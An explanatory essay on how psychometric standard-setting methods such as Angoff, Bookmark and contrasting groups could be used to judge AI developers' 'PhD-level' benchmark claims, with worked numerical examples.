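# Expert-level claims about AI and the methods for setting cut scores

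## What an expert-level claim says and what a cut score is

Standard setting is a documented procedure for choosing a cut score, the lowest test score that counts as reaching a particular level of performance. Licensing agencies, medical boards, school systems and language examiners use it to decide which results count as a pass, as "proficient", or as a given level of French. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, have devised and criticised methods for setting cut scores since Leo Nedelsky published an early one in 1954.

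AI developers report a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and describe the result as graduate, PhD or expert level. They are placing the model in a category of human competence, much as a licensing board does when it passes a candidate. Readers can therefore ask developers what candidates ask licensing boards, which is why the category requires this score and not a lower or higher one.

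### One claim and four readings

Google released its model Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind wrote that the model "demonstrates PhD-level reasoning". They cited scores of 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of questions at the frontier of academic knowledge, and 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The press repeated the phrase, for example in The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2025). Sam Altman of OpenAI had already used the same label to market GPT-5, which Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar* mentions unsympathetically. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, now lists both benchmarks as "legacy" evaluations.

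A claim that a model is "PhD level" can mean at least four things. The model may have matched the average score of some group of experts, or it may have beaten a certain percentage of them, which is the form of OpenAI's percentile claims for GPT-4. It may have passed a threshold that a profession uses to admit members. Or the developer may mean that the model can do what experts do, both on the test and outside it.

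An invented example shows the differences. Suppose five chemists with doctorates take a test of 100 questions and score 52, 60, 66, 74 and 88, and a model scores 70. The chemists' mean is 68, so the model is slightly better than the average expert. It beat three of the five, or 60%. If a professional body has set the pass mark at 75, the model fails, and so do four of the five chemists, which ought to raise doubts about the pass mark or the chemists' expertise. These figures don't show whether the model could plan a synthesis or notice that a sample is contaminated.

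Real claims use all of these meanings. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work tasks, measures the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with a human's. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives a score of 13.7% for the older GPT-4o and nearly three times that for GPT-5. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the humans would score above 50% if there were any ties. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its protein designers found Mythos 5 "matches or beats skilled human operators", which compares it with some skilled people on one kind of task. Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) uses the broadest meaning, defining artificial general intelligence as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer. Mollick thought Claude Fable 5.2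 almost met this test but still fell well behind people in important areas.

### Reading a score against people and against content

A norm-referenced interpretation compares a score with other people's scores. Cizek's *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* gives the example of a credentialing exam whose pass mark is one standard deviation below the group's mean. The five chemists' scores have a standard deviation of about 14, so that rule would put the mark near 54, and the model would pass comfortably. If five first-year doctoral students who score 35, 41, 44, 50 and 55 replace the chemists, the mark drops to about 37, and the model outscores everyone with the same 70 correct answers. The comparison group is called the reference population, and here it alone accounts for the change in the pass mark and the model's rank.

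A criterion-referenced interpretation describes what the test taker can do, regardless of how others score. Under this interpretation, a score of 70 might mean that the model reliably solves textbook problems in reaction kinetics but usually fails when it has to infer a mechanism from raw data. The score would mean the same thing whether the comparison group were chemists or students. Nedelsky wanted a pass mark of this kind, which he called absolute. It would depend on the instructor's judgement of adequate achievement, not on how the rest of the class did.

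Zieky and Perie argue in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the testing organisation ETS, that all cut scores ultimately rest on norms, because a judgement of what people should be able to do depends on a belief about what people can do. They point out that nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes to count as proficient in physical education. Expert-level claims clearly depend on norms too, because calling a list of skills expert-level requires a view of what experts can do.

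### The standard and the number

Most later work relies on the psychometrician Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. The performance standard is a concept, "the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose", and the passing score is the point on the score scale that puts this concept into operation. For example, the standard might be "competent to practise as a pharmacist" and the passing score 132 out of 200 on this year's paper. If next year's paper is harder, the passing score should fall even though the standard hasn't changed. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, adds that establishing the standard is a policy decision, and that "standard-setting methods" only translate an existing policy into a number.

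Cizek defines standard setting by its procedure, as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that ends in a number separating two or more degrees of performance. He took the model from the legal idea of due process. People respect a court's verdict partly because the court followed its rules, and a cut score earns respect in a similar way. The definition deliberately omits any "true" cut score. Early researchers often assumed that one existed and that the panel's task was to estimate it. Most specialists gave up that assumption after a sharp dispute in the late 1970s over whether cut scores are arbitrary. Lorrie Shepard described the standard as "a psychological construct in the judges' minds", and Zieky and Perie state that even perfectly chosen and trained judges would not find a true cut score, because none exists.

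No natural boundary marks where expertise begins, so to defend an expert-level claim, a developer must state a concept of expertise and explain how someone got from that concept to the cut score. Some cut scores are still better than others, because panels differ in how well they know the field and whether they follow their rules.

### Labels and descriptions

A level label is the word or phrase that names a category, such as "Basic", "Proficient", "Advanced" or "PhD-level". Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) write in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* that labels may have little technical basis but clearly have rhetorical value, because one word conveys a great deal about what a result means. They therefore want test makers to choose labels that fit the test's purpose and the inferences it can support.

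A level description explains a label in a few sentences on what people at that level know and can do. For example, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which surveys the achievement of American pupils, has descriptions for fourth-grade reading. Pupils at the basic level should understand the overall meaning of a text and make simple inferences. Proficient pupils should also draw conclusions from the text and connect it clearly with their own experience. Advanced pupils should judge a text critically and show some awareness of how authors use literary devices. A teacher who disagrees with the category "proficient" can point to specific requirements in its description.

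Good descriptions are difficult to write. According to Cizek and colleagues, outsiders learn nothing from a vague description, but a detailed one will almost always be false of somebody in the category. Two pupils can reach the same total by answering different questions, so a pupil classed as proficient may lack one of the listed skills and have one from the level above. This problem is likely to be worse for AI models if their strengths are as uneven as Mollick reports. If a human chemist scores 70, we can make a fair guess about which questions the chemist got right, but the same guess about a model is less reliable.

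### From a purpose to a cut score

A defensible claim needs a purpose, a level description, a borderline performer, a cut score and evidence, and each depends on the one before it.

Zieky and Perie begin by asking policymakers to write down why they want a cut score and which decisions it will serve. One test may need several cut scores. In their example, a university may reasonably require better English from graduate students of English than from graduate students of mathematics. Similarly, a hospital choosing a model to draft radiology reports and a laboratory deciding whether a model needs safeguards against biological misuse may both ask whether the model performs at expert level. The hospital worries about passing a weak model and the laboratory about overlooking a strong one, so they have reason to set different cut scores.

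Once the purpose is clear, people who know the field write the level description, ideally before anyone discusses scores. The panel members, called judges in the literature, then have to picture a borderline performer, someone who only just belongs to the level. Zieky and Perie warn that thinking about the average member of a category will not help, because the boundary lies between the weakest person who belongs and the strongest who does not.

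That warning applies to AI benchmarks, where the usual human baseline is the average score of a sample of experts. In the chemistry example, the average was 68, but one of the five chemists scored 52. If all five are experts, the expert range includes scores at least as low as 52, so a model that scored 58 would be in that range despite falling below the average. A cut score set at the average therefore excludes some experts. A developer may still prefer it as a stricter test, but then the honest wording is "above the average of these experts".

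The judges use one of several methods to turn their picture of a borderline performer into a number. In the most common, the Angoff method, they estimate for each question how many of 100 borderline performers would answer it correctly, then add up the proportions. Licensing exams mostly use the method to find minimal competence, but Ricker notes that it can work equally well for a standard of excellence if the judges picture "minimally excellent" performers. Setting an expert-level cut score is therefore an ordinary use of an existing method. The panel only recommends a number, which the responsible authority adopts, adjusts or rejects.

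The professional *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (1999) ask testing programmes to document the rationale and procedure behind each cut score, the judges' qualifications and how closely the judges agreed. Zieky and Perie advise keeping records detailed enough for someone to reconstruct and defend every step later. An expert-level claim also depends on construct validity, which is the extent to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct, the ability that the test is supposed to measure. A claim of PhD-level reasoning therefore needs evidence that a high score comes from the kind of reasoning that doctoral work requires, rather than from something else that raises scores, such as having seen the questions before.

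### Ability, difficulty and the Rasch model

A percentage mixes two things, how able the test taker is and how hard the questions are. An item response model separates them. It is a formula giving the chance of a correct answer from the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty, and the simplest version is the Rasch model:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. P is 0.5 when θ equals b, approaches 1 as θ rises above b, and approaches 0 as θ falls below b.

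Suppose a borderline expert with an ability of 1 takes a test of three questions with difficulties −1, 0 and 2. The formula gives probabilities of a correct answer of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27. These add up to an expected score of 1.88 out of three, or 63%, which would be the cut score on this test. On a harder test, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, the same person's probabilities are 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12, and the cut score would be 30%. The cut score falls by more than half even though the performance standard is still an ability of 1.

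Researchers already fit this formula to language models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a scale built from the answers of a panel of reference models. It keeps only questions that at least one of the models passes between 20% and 80% of the time, because questions that every model nearly always passes or nearly always fails tell us little about any model's position on the scale. Such a scale orders models and questions, but placing a human expert on it requires answers from people or judgments about how people would answer.

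### What the usual benchmark claim leaves out

Measured against these requirements, the Gemini 3 claim consists only of a label and two scores. The post by Pichai and colleagues doesn't describe what PhD-level reasoning involves, include a comparison group of PhD holders or give the score at which the level begins. If 91.9% on GPQA Diamond and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam both demonstrate that level, the cut scores must be at or below those figures, but a reader cannot tell whether 30% on Humanity's Last Exam would also have been enough. The two results are compatible under the Rasch model. If all questions within each benchmark are treated as equally hard and lucky guesses are ignored, Gemini 3's ability is about 2.4 units above the difficulty of GPQA Diamond and 0.5 below that of Humanity's Last Exam. These estimates compare Gemini 3 with the questions, not with PhD holders.

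The label probably comes from the questions. The G in GPQA stands for "graduate-level", and journalists describe the benchmark as a test of PhD-level science questions. Kaftandjieva (2004), in *Standard Setting*, a guide for European language examiners, distinguishes two standards that this usage conflates. A content standard concerns what someone should know, and a performance standard concerns "how good is good enough". Using questions written for doctoral students partly settles the content standard but leaves the performance standard open. A person can get 40% of a doctoral exam right without being close to earning a doctorate, and a person with a doctorate may score no higher outside a narrow field.

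Some benchmark builders supply part of what is missing. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in second-language teaching, includes a study in which domain experts rated whether the tasks were authentic and the marking criteria adequate. Both measures reached their targets in all 12 areas of competence. The individual ratings were noisier. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently ratings of different items go together and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.53 for authenticity and 0.61 for adequacy, and stable differences in severity between raters accounted for 27–33% of the variance. The study provides real evidence about the test's content and reports its weaknesses, but it does not yet establish what score a competent language teacher would get.

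A claim can also have a purpose and a description without a cut score. Kaftandjieva notes that examiners of speaking and writing often match a performance directly to a verbal description, without scoring it first. Anthropic does something comparable in its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Its CB-2 risk threshold is the capability of "functionally replacing rare expert talent", and the company regards such talent as the limiting factor in developing novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the threshold, and released the related Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

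## Cut scores from judgements about the questions

A panel of judges can set a cut score by reading the test and predicting how an imaginary borderline performer would do on each question. Together, the predictions give the score such a person should get. The Angoff, Nedelsky, Ebel and Bookmark methods all work this way but differ in the kind of prediction the judges make. Most need only a dozen or so judges, which is useful for AI benchmarks because experts willing to sit a long exam are hard to find. Zieky and Perie recommend a "reality check" against the scores of real test takers, since it is hard to predict an imaginary person's answers.

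### The Angoff method, step by step

William Angoff described the method in a 1971 chapter on scaling and norming tests, and credited it to Ledyard Tucker. In the main text, judges decide whether a "minimally acceptable person" would answer each question correctly. Cizek, in *Setting Passing Scores*, traces the version most programmes now use to a footnote, where Angoff suggested that judges could instead state the probability of a correct answer.

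Organisers first choose the judges. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15, who should know both the subject and the people taking the test. The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) describes panels that set levels for a survey of American adults' reading and number skills. The committee considered inviting college faculty, but worried that people who teach mainly at colleges would struggle to judge adults with weak literacy. By the same reasoning, a panel on doctoral-level chemistry needs people who supervise and examine doctoral students, since the field's most famous researchers may rarely meet anyone on the borderline.

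The judges then discuss the level description until they have roughly the same borderline performer in mind. For a benchmark, they must also settle the performer's field and working conditions, which school examiners can usually take for granted. On a test that mixes physics, chemistry and biology, the panel has to decide whether the borderline chemist answers the biology questions too. It also has to decide such things as how much time the chemist has and whether textbooks or a search engine are allowed. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that allowing a tool changes what a test measures, from what people can do unaided to what they can do with the tool. An estimate of 40% for a chemist working from memory might become 80% for the same chemist with a library.

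Judges usually take the test as part of their training. Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, reports that judges for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the American school survey, often take part of it under the same conditions as pupils and then practise the rating task on sample questions. Judges may underestimate a question's difficulty if they see the answer beforehand, but they may feel that they are being tested themselves if they never see it. Zieky and Perie therefore suggest letting judges attempt the questions first and then giving them the answer key to use while making their estimates.

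Next, each judge estimates the chance that the borderline performer would answer each question correctly. A judge who finds this hard can imagine 100 such people and estimate how many would answer correctly. On a multiple-choice question, the estimate should ordinarily be at least the chance of guessing correctly, which is 25% with four options.

The judges then compare estimates. In Zieky and Perie's procedure, each judge announces an estimate, and the panel moves on if the estimates are within about 10 percentage points of each other. Otherwise, one judge with a high estimate and one with a low estimate explain their reasons, and anyone may change their estimate. Organisers often give the judges feedback between rounds. Wyse lists seven kinds, including where each judge's cut score lies relative to the others, how many real test takers answered each question correctly, and what share of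 them would pass. A benchmark's organisers could give a panel the same information about human experts. Showing the panel which models would pass would be a mistake, because judges with a view on how good the models are could then move the cut score to match it.

The panel repeats the ratings, usually once or twice. Cizek gives an example in which 13 judges rated ten questions over two rounds. The lowest average among the judges rose from 57% to 63% and the highest fell from 82% to 79%, while the overall average hardly changed, from 72.6% to 73.8%.

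To get the cut score, the organisers average the final estimates for each question and add up the averages. Peh and colleagues write this as:

C = Σᵢ p̄ᵢ, where p̄ᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is judge j's estimate for question i, J is the number of judges, p̄ᵢ is the average estimate for question i, and C is the cut score. Adding up each judge's estimates and then averaging the totals gives the same result.

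### Five judges and a cut score of 69

Suppose five judges rate the 100-question chemistry test from the earlier example, and each question has four options. Zieky and Perie recommend more judges, but using five keeps the arithmetic short. The table shows the judges' final estimates for three of the questions and their totals for the whole test.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Judge E | Average |
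|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a redox equation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Predict the main product of a reaction | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Infer a mechanism from rate data | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| The other 97 questions together | 60.20 | 64.00 | 68.00 | 68.85 | 73.75 | 66.96 |
| Total | 62 | 66 | 70 | 71 | 76 | 69 |

The cut score is 69. The three questions contribute 0.94, 0.70 and 0.40 to it, and the other 97 contribute the rest. The judges' totals differ by up to 14 questions, so another five judges might well have set a different score.

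Organisers can also combine the totals with the median, which is 70, or with a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest totals and is 69, the same as the mean. The choice hardly matters here, but a single judge with a total of 95 would pull up the mean and leave the median nearly unchanged. Organisers should choose the rule before they see the totals. Otherwise, as Zieky and Perie warn, judges with the highest and lowest totals may suspect that someone is discriminating against them.

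The model that scored 70 passes by one question, but only two of the five chemists with doctorates pass, with scores of 74 and 88. As with the pass mark of 75 in the earlier example, either the cut score or the chemists' expertise is in doubt. The ratings can't show which, so the method needs a reality check. Even if the judges are exactly right, a borderline expert will average 69 and so fail about half the time.

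The Angoff method works for multiple-choice and short-answer questions and doesn't need data on anyone's answers. It does need judges who can read every question, which is difficult to arrange if the developers keep the test secret to stop it leaking into training data. Zieky and Perie describe how to avoid this problem by setting the cut score on another version of the test and linking the two versions statistically. The cut score is also easy to correct. If the question on rate data turns out to be faulty, subtracting its average of 0.40 from the sum gives a new cut score of 68.6 out of 99.

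The main drawback is the time required. By Zieky and Perie's planning figures, a two-day meeting with 13 judges and four staff takes 26 judge-days and eight staff-days, not counting the time to write up the results. That is a substantial expense for an academic benchmark but a small one for a company that spends heavily on training models.

### Yes or no instead of a probability

James Impara and Barbara Plake revived Angoff's original version in 1997 and called it the yes/no method. For each question, each judge writes Y if they think the borderline performer would answer correctly and N if not. A judge's cut score is the number of Ys, and the panel's is the average across judges. *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) gives an invented example with six judges and 12 questions. In the final round the judges said yes 58% of the time, so the cut score was about seven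 out of 12.

Impara and Plake also asked judges to think of one real person on the borderline, and compared the results with those of an ordinary Angoff panel. The cut scores were similar, but the yes/no judges differed less from each other and changed their minds less between rounds. Judges in a later study by Chinn and Hertz found the yes/no decisions easier, but their ratings varied more than those of the Angoff group. Chinn and Hertz thought differences in how they selected and instructed the judges might explain this.

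A more basic weakness of the method is that a yes or no rounds every probability to 1 or 0. On the three questions above, Judge C's estimates of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.35 become yes, yes and no, for a total of two. The original estimates also add up to two because the rounding errors cancel, but they don't cancel if the questions are all about equally hard. On a test of 100 questions like the one about the reaction product, each with a probability of 0.70, the Angoff cut score would be 70 and the yes/no cut score 100. The yes/no method is therefore a poor choice for benchmarks that keep only questions within a narrow band of difficulty. It suits tests whose questions range from easy to very hard and whose judges know actual people near the boundary.

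Tasks that earn partial credit need another variant, the extended Angoff method, in which judges estimate the average number of points a borderline performer would earn. In Cizek and colleagues' example, eight tasks scored from one to four contribute about 21 points and the yes/no questions contribute seven, for a cut score of about 28 out of 44. A benchmark that grades essays or reports against a marking scheme could use this variant if the judges know the scheme well enough to predict marks.

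### Nedelsky's and Ebel's methods

Nedelsky's method works only with multiple-choice questions. For each question, the judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline performer would recognise as wrong. The expected score is 1 divided by the number of answers left, on the assumption that this person guesses among them. If a borderline chemist can rule out two of four options, the question counts for 1/2. If the chemist can rule out only one, it counts for 1/3. Suppose a judge thinks the chemist could rule out every wrong answer on 40 of the 100 questions, all but one on another 40, and all but two on the last 20. The judge's total is 40 + 20 + 6.7, or 66.7.

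With four options, the only possible values are 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1, so no judge can express the 0.70 that the panel gave to the question about the reaction product. Lorrie Shepard suspected that judges avoid 1 because it means that every borderline performer would get the question right. She thought this was why Nedelsky's method often produces lower cut scores than the others. People also don't always guess at random between the answers they can't rule out. To use the method, a benchmark would need plausible wrong answers on every question and judges specialised enough to know which of them would fool a borderline expert. The method can also flag questions that may be defective, if judges work without the answer key and several of them cross out the official answer.

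In Ebel's method, judges first sort the questions by difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and relevance (essential, important, acceptable or questionable), which makes a grid of 12 cells. They then estimate what percentage of the questions in each cell a borderline performer would get right. The cut score is the sum of each percentage multiplied by the number of questions in its cell. In an example that Cizek adapts from Ebel, five judges each sort 100 questions, making 500 placements. They place questions in the "important, easy" cell 106 times and expect a borderline performer to get 90% of the questions there right, so the cell contributes 106 × 90 = 9,540. The products for all the cells add up to 37,630, and dividing by 500 gives 75.26%, or 76 questions after rounding up.

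Judges find it hard to separate difficulty from relevance. *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* also describes the procedure as more complex and burdensome for judges than other methods that rely on the test's content. Critics also ask why a test should contain questions of questionable relevance at all. For AI benchmarks, that objection is a reason to try the method. A benchmark's developers would have to state what an expert in the field needs to know, because the judges couldn't rate relevance without it. If the judges then placed a third of the questions in the "questionable" row, readers would have good reason to doubt that the benchmark measures expertise, whatever the cut score.

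### The Bookmark method

Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced the Bookmark method in 1996 to make the judges' task easier. The organisers print the questions in a booklet, one per page, from the easiest to the hardest. A judge reads from the front and asks on each page whether the borderline performer would be likely to answer correctly. The judge places a bookmark at the first question where the answer is no. The organisers then discuss the placements with the judges, show them data on question difficulty and pass rates, and let them move their bookmarks, usually over three rounds.

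The organisers define "likely" as a response probability, usually 67%, or two in three. The judge then looks for the point in the booklet where the borderline performer's chance of success drops below that value. Wyse regards the method as a relative of Angoff's because judges still compare a probability with a threshold on every page. Others disagree, and say that ordering the questions turns the task into finding a place on a scale of difficulty.

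The organisers use an item response model to find the ability at which a person has a 67% chance of answering the question at the boundary correctly. They then work out what that person would score on the whole test, so the cut score is not the number of pages before the bookmark. Cizek and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-point reading test for 11-year-olds in Britain. Twelve judges set the boundary for a minimal level of reading, and all of them chose questions on page two, five or six. The abilities corresponding to their choices averaged about −1.6, which gave a cut score of about 15. The cut score is higher than the page numbers because a pupil with a two-in-three chance on those questions also has some chance on each of the many harder ones, which raises the expected score.

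The method handles open-ended tasks by giving each one a page for every point a person can earn on it. Judges can also easily set several cut scores in one sitting. After placing a bookmark for the borderline doctoral graduate, a judge can read on and place another for the borderline leading specialist. The National Research Council cites an estimate that, by 2001, more than half of American states used the method for school tests. Smaller projects can use it too. *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency* describes a panel of eleven who used Rasch difficulties and a response probability of 67% to separate low from functional reading.

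### How the response probability moves the cut score

The Rasch model shows how much depends on the definition of "likely". Let b be the difficulty of the last question before the bookmark and R the response probability. The cut lies at the ability θ where the chance of a correct answer equals R:

1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))) = R

Solving for θ gives:

θ = b + ln(R/(1 − R))

If the response probability R is 1/2, the logarithm is zero and the cut lies at b. If R is 2/3, then R/(1 − R) is 2 and the cut lies at b + ln 2, about 0.69 higher. Cizek and colleagues give 0.708 because they use 0.67 rather than 2/3. If R is 80%, the cut lies at b + ln 4, or about b + 1.39.

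The choice of response probability can change the cut score considerably, even when the judge, the bookmark and the test stay the same. Suppose a test has the three questions from the earlier Rasch example, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, and the last question before a judge's bookmark has a difficulty of 1. With a response probability of 1/2, the cut is at an ability of 1 and the expected score is 63%, as before. The expected score rises to 74% with a response probability of 2/3, and to 83% with a response probability of 4/5.

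In principle this shouldn't matter, because a judge who understands the instruction will move the bookmark. Suppose the borderline expert has an ability of 1.7. If asked for the last question this person has at least an even chance of answering correctly, the judge should pick one with a difficulty of 1.7. For a two-in-three chance the right difficulty is about 1.0, and for an 80% chance about 0.3. A stricter meaning of "likely" leads to an earlier bookmark, but it also raises the ability that a given bookmark implies, so the cut score stays the same. Wyse notes that even a perfect judge may find no question of the right difficulty in the booklet and have to place the bookmark to one side of the gap.

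### Whether judges compensate

The National Research Council's committee tested this in July 2004. It divided 42 specialists in adult education into groups, and told each group to use a response probability of 80%, 67% or 50%. These are the median results for the basic level of quantitative literacy, with eight to ten judges in each condition:

| Response probability | Bookmark position | Cut score | Adults below the cut score |
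|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 283 | 51.7% |
| 67% | 10.5 | 244 | 29.2% |
| 50% | 11 | 235 | 25.4% |

The judges using 80% placed their bookmarks latest, when they should have placed them earliest. As a result, the proportion of American adults below the basic level was about twice as high under one instruction as under another. Judges did better on the intermediate level of document literacy, where the bookmarks moved in the right direction, from 43.5 for 80% to 51 for 67% and 54 for 50%. The cut scores for 80% and 67% were less than nine points apart, but the one for 50% was about 40 points lower still. Across the whole experiment, the bookmarks tended to move in the right direction, but usually not by a statistically significant amount, while the differences between the cut scores usually were significant.

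Most of the judges seem to have understood the direction of the adjustment but not its size. In a questionnaire afterwards, 27 out of 37 correctly described how they would have moved their bookmarks under a different instruction. *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting* reports another experiment, which randomly assigned content experts to a response probability of 67% or 80%. The two groups' cut scores also differed substantially.

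The method's developers had anticipated this problem. They argued that judges' misunderstanding of the response probability doesn't invalidate a cut score, just as people's ignorance of item response theory doesn't invalidate a test score. The comparison isn't convincing, because a judge's misunderstanding directly affects the cut score, while a pupil's score doesn't depend on whether the pupil understands the statistics behind it. The National Research Council decided that the results didn't discredit a carefully run procedure. It kept 67% because the developers recommended it and nothing in the data favoured another value.

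There are mathematical arguments for both 1/2 and 2/3. Under the Rasch model, the information a question gives about a person's ability is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer, and this is greatest when P is 1/2. Huynh considered only the information from a correct answer, which is P²(1 − P) and is greatest when P is 2/3. Neither calculation determines how reliably an expert ought to answer. The National Research Council thought a stricter value such as 80% suits licensing exams, where examiners need to be confident that a candidate has mastered the material. *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (Lin, 2006) counts the choice of value among the method's unresolved issues.

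An AI developer who used the Bookmark method could make "expert level" easier to reach just by setting the response probability at 50%. To prevent this, the developer should fix that value before testing any model. Having some panelists use a second value would also show readers how much the result depends on the choice.

### Whose answers put the questions in order

The Bookmark method needs an estimate of every question's difficulty based on people's answers, which few benchmarks have. In the National Research Council's study, the order of the questions came from the answers of the adults who took the survey. Benchmark developers usually have many answers from models but few from people, so they might be tempted to use the models' error rates instead.

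Ordering the booklet by difficulty for models would undermine the judges' task. Suppose that five questions, A to E, have difficulties of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 for people. A borderline expert with an ability of 1.7 has at least a two-in-three chance on A, B and C, but not on D or E. If the booklet follows the human order, the judge says yes three times and then no twice, so it is obvious where to place the bookmark. Now suppose that the order of difficulty for models is A, D, B, E, C. In a booklet with that order, the same judge says yes, no, yes, no, yes. A bookmark at the first no would leave out B and C, which the borderline expert can probably answer. Zieky and Perie advise facilitators to have judges read past their bookmarks and check that the later questions also get a no. This booklet would fail that check because B and C come after the bookmark and get a yes.

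Models and people may well differ in this way. In about 700 simulated runs of workplace tasks, Peh and colleagues found that many of the familiar ways of making a task hard had little effect on a current model working alone. They didn't directly compare the order of difficulty for models and people, but their result suggests that a feature which slows a person down may make little difference to a model. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* builds its difficulty scale from the answers of reference models, so a panel couldn't use its order of difficulty to judge human experts.

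Collecting enough human answers to estimate each question's difficulty is expensive. Under the Rasch model, even if the respondents' abilities are known exactly, the standard error of a question's difficulty is at least 2/√N, where N is the number of respondents. With 25 experts per question, it is at least 0.4, more than half the distance between a response probability of 1/2 and one of 2/3. With 100 experts, it is at least 0.2. A benchmark without that many answers would do better with the Angoff method, which doesn't depend on an order of difficulty.

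## Cut scores from the scores and work of real people

Judges can assess people they know or work they have read instead of imagining a borderline performer. The organisers then look at those people's scores and set the cut score where the judgements change. Most professionals already make such judgements, for example when a supervisor decides whether a doctoral student can run an experiment alone. Zieky and Perie prefer these methods wherever organisers can get judgements they trust, and treat the question-based methods as the fallback.

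### The contrasting-groups method

In a contrasting-groups study, the organisers classify people as qualified or unqualified without using the test, give everyone the test, and set the cut score where it best separates the two groups. Cizek describes an early version from 1976 that compared pupils who had received effective teaching in the subject with pupils who had not. In later versions, judges classify people individually.

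The judges need to know both the people and the level required, and they have to judge the skills that the test measures, as they are at the time of the test. Zieky and Perie strongly recommend hiding the scores from the judges, who might otherwise use the first few people's scores as a standard for everyone else. On the chemistry test, supervisors could classify their own students, but might give credit for hard work or good writing. A doctorate is easier to check, but universities award it for original research, which a test of 100 questions may not measure.

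The organisers then work out what share of the people at each score are qualified. The usual cut score is the point where the share reaches 50%, because anyone above it is more likely to be qualified than not. In small samples, the share goes up and down as scores rise. Suppose the organisers classify ten people in each five-point band from 46–50 to 66–70, and find that 2, 5, 4, 7 and 9 of them are qualified. The share reaches 50% in the second band, falls to 40% and then rises again. Averaging each band with its two neighbours gives 37%, 53% and 67% for the middle three bands, and the smoothed share passes 50% at a score of about 57. Zieky and Perie suggest choosing the smoothing method before collecting the data, so that nobody can accuse the organisers of picking the one that gives the cut score they want.

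### Calculating the cut from two averages

If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the organisers can calculate the cut score from the averages and standard deviations. Suppose experts average 70 on a test and non-experts average 40, both with a standard deviation of 12. Let p be the proportion of experts among the people taking the test. At a score of x, there are as many experts as non-experts when:

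p · exp(−(x − 70)²/288) = (1 − p) · exp(−(x − 40)²/288)

The 288 is twice the square of 12. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

((x − 40)² − (x − 70)²)/288 = ln((1 − p)/p)

The x² terms cancel, which leaves 60x − 3,300 on top of the fraction. Solving for x gives:

x = 55 + 4.8 ln((1 − p)/p)

With equal numbers of experts and non-experts, the logarithm is zero and the cut score is 55, halfway between the averages. If one person in five is an expert, (1 − p)/p is 4, its logarithm is 1.386, and the cut score rises to about 61.7. Both figures assume that passing a non-expert is as bad as failing an expert. If it is worse, the cut score should be higher.

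The cut score rises because non-experts now have more chances to pass by luck. Among 100 people, 20 of them experts, a cut score of 55 would on average fail 2.1 experts and pass 8.5 non-experts, a total of 10.6 mistakes. A cut score of 61.7 would fail 4.9 experts but pass only 2.8 non-experts, a total of 7.7 mistakes.

Choosing p for an AI model is hard because the model doesn't come from a population with a known share of experts. Researchers who recruit 50 experts and 50 non-experts have in effect chosen a p of one half, whatever the proportion is elsewhere. That may be a reasonable convention for models, but developers should state it. A model that scored 58 would pass under this convention but fail if p were one in five.

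### Small groups and uneven spreads

Medical educators often use contrasting groups to set pass marks on surgical simulators. *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies* (Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi, 2018) collected results from such studies, many with only about ten experts. In one study, 11 trainees and ten experienced endoscopists performed two simulated colonoscopies. On one of the colonoscopies, the trainees averaged 93 points and the experienced group averaged 460. The midpoint is 276, but the normal curves fitted to the two groups' scores crossed at 235 because the trainees' scores were closer together.

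The method worked poorly on the other colonoscopy. The experienced endoscopists averaged 107 and the comparison group 41. The cut score was 93, and seven of the ten experienced endoscopists failed. Even the fitted curves predicted that about 45% of them would fail, a poor result for a pass mark meant to recognise experience. The calculation was correct, but the experienced group's scores were so spread out that no cut score could have separated the groups well.

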